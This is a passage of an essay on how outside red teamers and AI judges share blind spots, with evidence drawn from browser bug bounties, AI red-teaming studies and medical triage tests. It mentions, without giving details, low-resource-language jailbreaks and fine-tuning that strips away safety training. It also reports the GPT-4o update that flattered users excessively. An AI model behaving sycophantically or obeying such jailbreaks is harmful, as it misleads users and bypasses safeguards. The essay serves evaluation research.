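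Adding seven more testers with the same blind spot would lower the figure only to 15.0%. Adding one Hausa speaker instead, who also missed 30% of flaws but independently of the others, would lower it to about 4.6%.

Panels of AI models can share blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models reported a contradiction where there was none. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

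### Estimating how many flaws remain

Researchers can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose a company's staff find 60 flaws, outsiders find 40, and 12 are on both lists. The staff found 12 of the outsiders' 40 flaws, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all flaws, there are 200 in total (60 × 40 ÷ 12). The two lists contain 88 different flaws, so 112 would remain undiscovered.

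Flaws that neither group can find make this estimate too low. If the system had another 50 of them, the lists would look the same and the estimate would still be 200, but the true total would be 250. Flaws that are easy to find also make the estimate too low, because both groups find them and the overlap grows. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) discusses both problems. If the two groups used the same AI tool and 30 flaws were on both lists, the estimate would fall to 80. The company might then conclude that only ten flaws remained.

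The estimate can also be too high. If the staff concentrated on weapons and the outsiders on health advice, the overlap might be only three flaws, which would imply a total of 800. Someone also has to decide which reports describe the same flaw. A Hausa folk tale and a Yoruba one that each produce a different poison recipe could count as one flaw or two, and counting them as one raises the overlap.

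Software engineers have used the method for decades, but often with no way to check it. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts that Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs without knowing the true number of defects. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which developers leave the first team's discoveries unfixed until a second team has searched. It warns that the result may be of little use if the code changes quickly, as it does in AI products. Leaving known flaws in a public chatbot would also endanger its users, so a company would have to run this kind of test before release.

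### Insiders and outsiders in browser security

Some of the best evidence that outsiders find different flaws comes from web browsers. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied 25,358 security reports about Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 about Firefox. Outsiders filed 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

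Insiders' and outsiders' reports differed significantly in the type of weakness, its severity and the part of the browser affected. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that used memory outside its proper limits, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory the program had already released. Some of the differences probably came from what each group tested. About 79% of the outsiders' Chromium reports concerned the version the public uses, compared with 50% of the insiders'.

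A second person rediscovered only 4% to 12% of browser vulnerabilities, depending on the browser and version. This doesn't prove that the company would have missed the rest, because people can't rediscover a vulnerability once it's fixed, and developers fixed a fifth of them within five days.

Outsiders' findings also differed from the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. Relatively few of the outsiders' reports concerned the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often. This comparison is much weaker, because Atefi and colleagues could identify only 55 exploited vulnerabilities across both browsers.

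### Where AI testers look

For AI, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, compared conversations from three red-teaming exercises: an earlier one by Anthropic, the 2023 event at DEF CON, and their own at Google. They also included conversations that ordinary users of a commercial system had flagged because it behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to sort them into 20 topics. The table gives each source's share for five of the topics, calculated from their counts:

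| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | Google | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | Under 1% | 12% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The three exercises covered very different topics, which supports the claim that separate groups miss different problems. Their instructions explain some of the difference, since Google told its testers to look for bias. But all three almost entirely missed the topic that users flagged most often, advice and recommendations. That gap may be less serious than it looks, because users can flag an answer that is merely unhelpful, while red teamers look for harm. Google's testers also couldn't upload files, which users of some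 AI products can do.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether a tester's background matters. Testers asked to make the model attack their own race or gender succeeded about as often as testers from other groups. Background mattered more when people judged the replies. Raters from the targeted group found hate speech in 50% of the conversations meant to produce it, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the difference was too small to rule out chance. A company that hires testers from varied backgrounds but raters from similar ones could still miss some harm.

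Testing can also be hard on people recruited from targeted groups. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which testers found the work taxing and felt that the AI was evaluating them.

### New discoveries and repeated ones

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it after users complained that ChatGPT had started to flatter them excessively. OpenAI later said that its automated evaluations had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of its evaluations before launch tracked sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company had told its testers to focus on tone and style.

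Users acting independently caught a flaw that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company had some warning, because some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but it launched the model anyway. The users needed no special protection to complain, so the case provides little evidence about the value of a safe harbor.

A study of ChatGPT Health shows more clearly what specialists can add. Doctors and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published it in February 2026, a month after OpenAI launched the service. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls it the first independent evaluation of the service's safety. The team wrote 60 patient scenarios. In 52% of the cases that clinicians considered emergencies, the tool didn't send the patient to an emergency room. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports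 that the tool handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

An earlier British study had already found that ordinary language models gave users the wrong level of urgency most of the time, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). The Mount Sinai team showed that a product designed for health questions still had the problem. OpenAI says the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company may have found the same errors in tests it never published, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a company missed a flaw or kept quiet about it.

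Research on neglected languages has also produced both new findings and repeated ones. The 2023 study of translated prompts by Yong, Menghini and Bach exposed a serious language gap, and the 2026 studies of Hausa, Yoruba and other languages mostly confirmed that it persists in newer models. That is useful to know, but a search for a new kind of flaw would reveal more. Longpre and colleagues credit outsiders with another early discovery, that customers could remove a model's safety training through the company's own fine-tuning service.

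Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored how much detail developers and outsiders published on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and energy use. On a scale from 0 to 3, the reports that developers released with 186 models averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison probably favors outsiders, because the team found the outside studies by searching for those subjects. The scores measure only detail, so they don't show whether the tests were sound or found anything new.

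Reuel and colleagues' interviews suggest that some gaps in companies' reports are deliberate. One person at a for-profit developer said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Outside testers can therefore add to companies' tests even when they know no more than the staff, because they have less reason to avoid awkward subjects.

### Shared tools, topics and funders

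Testers working separately can find the same bugs if they use the same tools. The security team for the Linux operating system used to receive two or three reports a week, but by March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Most described real bugs, but many were duplicates from people who had run similar AI tools on the same code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". It now tells people to treat such bugs as public, since others have probably found them too.

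Using a different AI model for each test may not help much. On one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Retraining the same model gives even less variety. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), adding a second version of a judge that differed only in its random starting point raised the panel's effective size by 0.11 judges.

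These studies measured judging, forecasting and answering questions, so they don't show how often different AI tools miss the same flaws. But many testers use AI to score replies. If a company and an outside researcher both rely on models that read Hausa poorly, both may mark the same dangerous answer as safe.

Shared question sets also limit what outsiders can find. If 20 teams run the same English benchmark on a new model, they check one another's scores without testing anything new. Majumdar and colleagues cite evidence that most red teaming is still done in English. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders mostly evaluate popular American models, followed by Chinese ones.

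Funders' influence is harder to measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor Gray Swan's 2025 competition, and OpenAI suggests topics to people who apply for its research credits. Researchers who follow those suggestions will tend to study risks the company already has in mind.

### The cost of working without a plan

Duplicate and minor reports take little effort to produce but a lot to check. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them cost $128,000 in staff time, before any fixes. Contrast Security sells security products, so it has an interest in the problem, but Stenberg describes a similar burden at curl. Reports there had become much more accurate by October 2026, but each still took hours or days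 to assess. In November, Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds, suggested that the worst of its flood of AI-prompted patches might be over (Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026)).

Some subjects get little attention from either developers or outsiders, because nobody is responsible for noticing the gaps. Only about 8% of the developers' reports that Reuel and colleagues reviewed covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders hardly covered the subject either, since developers hold most of the information about it.

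Uncoordinated evidence also doesn't show how many tests people ran in total. Suppose 100 teams test a safe model, and each has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw by mistake. About five will report one, and if the other 95 publish nothing, readers will see five studies that appear to confirm one another. Even a published success rate may not be a valid measure of safety, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when it is.

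The quality of outside testing also varies. Clinicians decided which of the Mount Sinai scenarios were emergencies, while neither scorer in the Hausa study had clinical training. Simply combining the two sets of results would not reliably show how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice.

A public register of tests, including those that found nothing, would reduce several of these problems. Researchers could keep their entries sealed until they finished, so that companies couldn't prepare for a particular test. Organizers could also assign neglected topics at random and let testers choose their own methods. Google's exercise suggests that assigning topics needn't make testing less varied. Weidinger and colleagues gave testers specific, randomly generated instructions, and the resulting conversations were no more repetitive than those from exercises with looser instructions.

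### The case for a few evaluators with deep access

Another approach would be to give a few well-funded evaluators deep access to models instead of relying on many outsiders with ordinary accounts. Even Longpre and colleagues partly agree, saying that rigorous research requires deep access, which companies rarely give. A professional team can also work through a planned list of risks and record the tests that found nothing.

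Suppose such a team misses only 10% of flaws, compared with the 15.5% that the three testers with a shared blind spot miss together. Adding one ordinary outsider who independently misses 30% of flaws would lower the combined figure to 3%. If the outsider could find only flaws that the team had already found, the figure would stay at 10%. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can catch what these teams miss.

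Outside testers probably can catch what companies miss on some subjects. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research from their comparison because those reports covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. A team testing whether a model will help with biological weapons may never ask it about tuberculosis treatment in Hausa, and access to the model's weights wouldn't make up for the lack of a Hausa speaker. But any number of outsiders with ordinary accounts could miss a dangerous ability that the model's safeguards conceal.

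A direct comparison of outside testers with a company's own would need the company's help. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* notes that outsiders have had little opportunity to study commercial red teams. A fair test would give both groups the same budget and the same unreleased model. Independent judges would then sort the flaws by type and severity without knowing which group had found them.

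### What safe harbors and data rights would change

A safe harbor or a right to data would remove some of the limits that outside testers share, but not others:

| Shared limit | Effect of a safe harbor | Effect of a right to data |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of bans, which steers people toward the same safe topics | Removes much of it, if the promise covers account suspensions | None |
| Not knowing what ordinary users ask | None | Could remove it for services covered by the DSA |
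| Facts that only the company holds, such as moderators' working conditions | None | Helps only if the facts bear on a systemic risk |
| Similar languages and professions | Helps if the promise covers people outside universities | Little, because internal data is only for members of research organizations |
| The same AI tools and benchmarks | None | Real conversations could inspire new test questions |
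| The same funders | None | None |

Who qualifies for a safe harbor matters as much as what it protects. A safe harbor limited to academics would mostly protect people who read the same papers and use the same benchmarks. Covering nurses, artists and journalists would probably do more than covering additional academics to keep testers from missing the same flaws, even if it added fewer people.

A right to data could also create a new blind spot shared by all researchers, because they would all depend on records the company prepared. If OpenAI's software labeled Hausa conversations as another language, every study based on its totals would undercount Hausa speakers.
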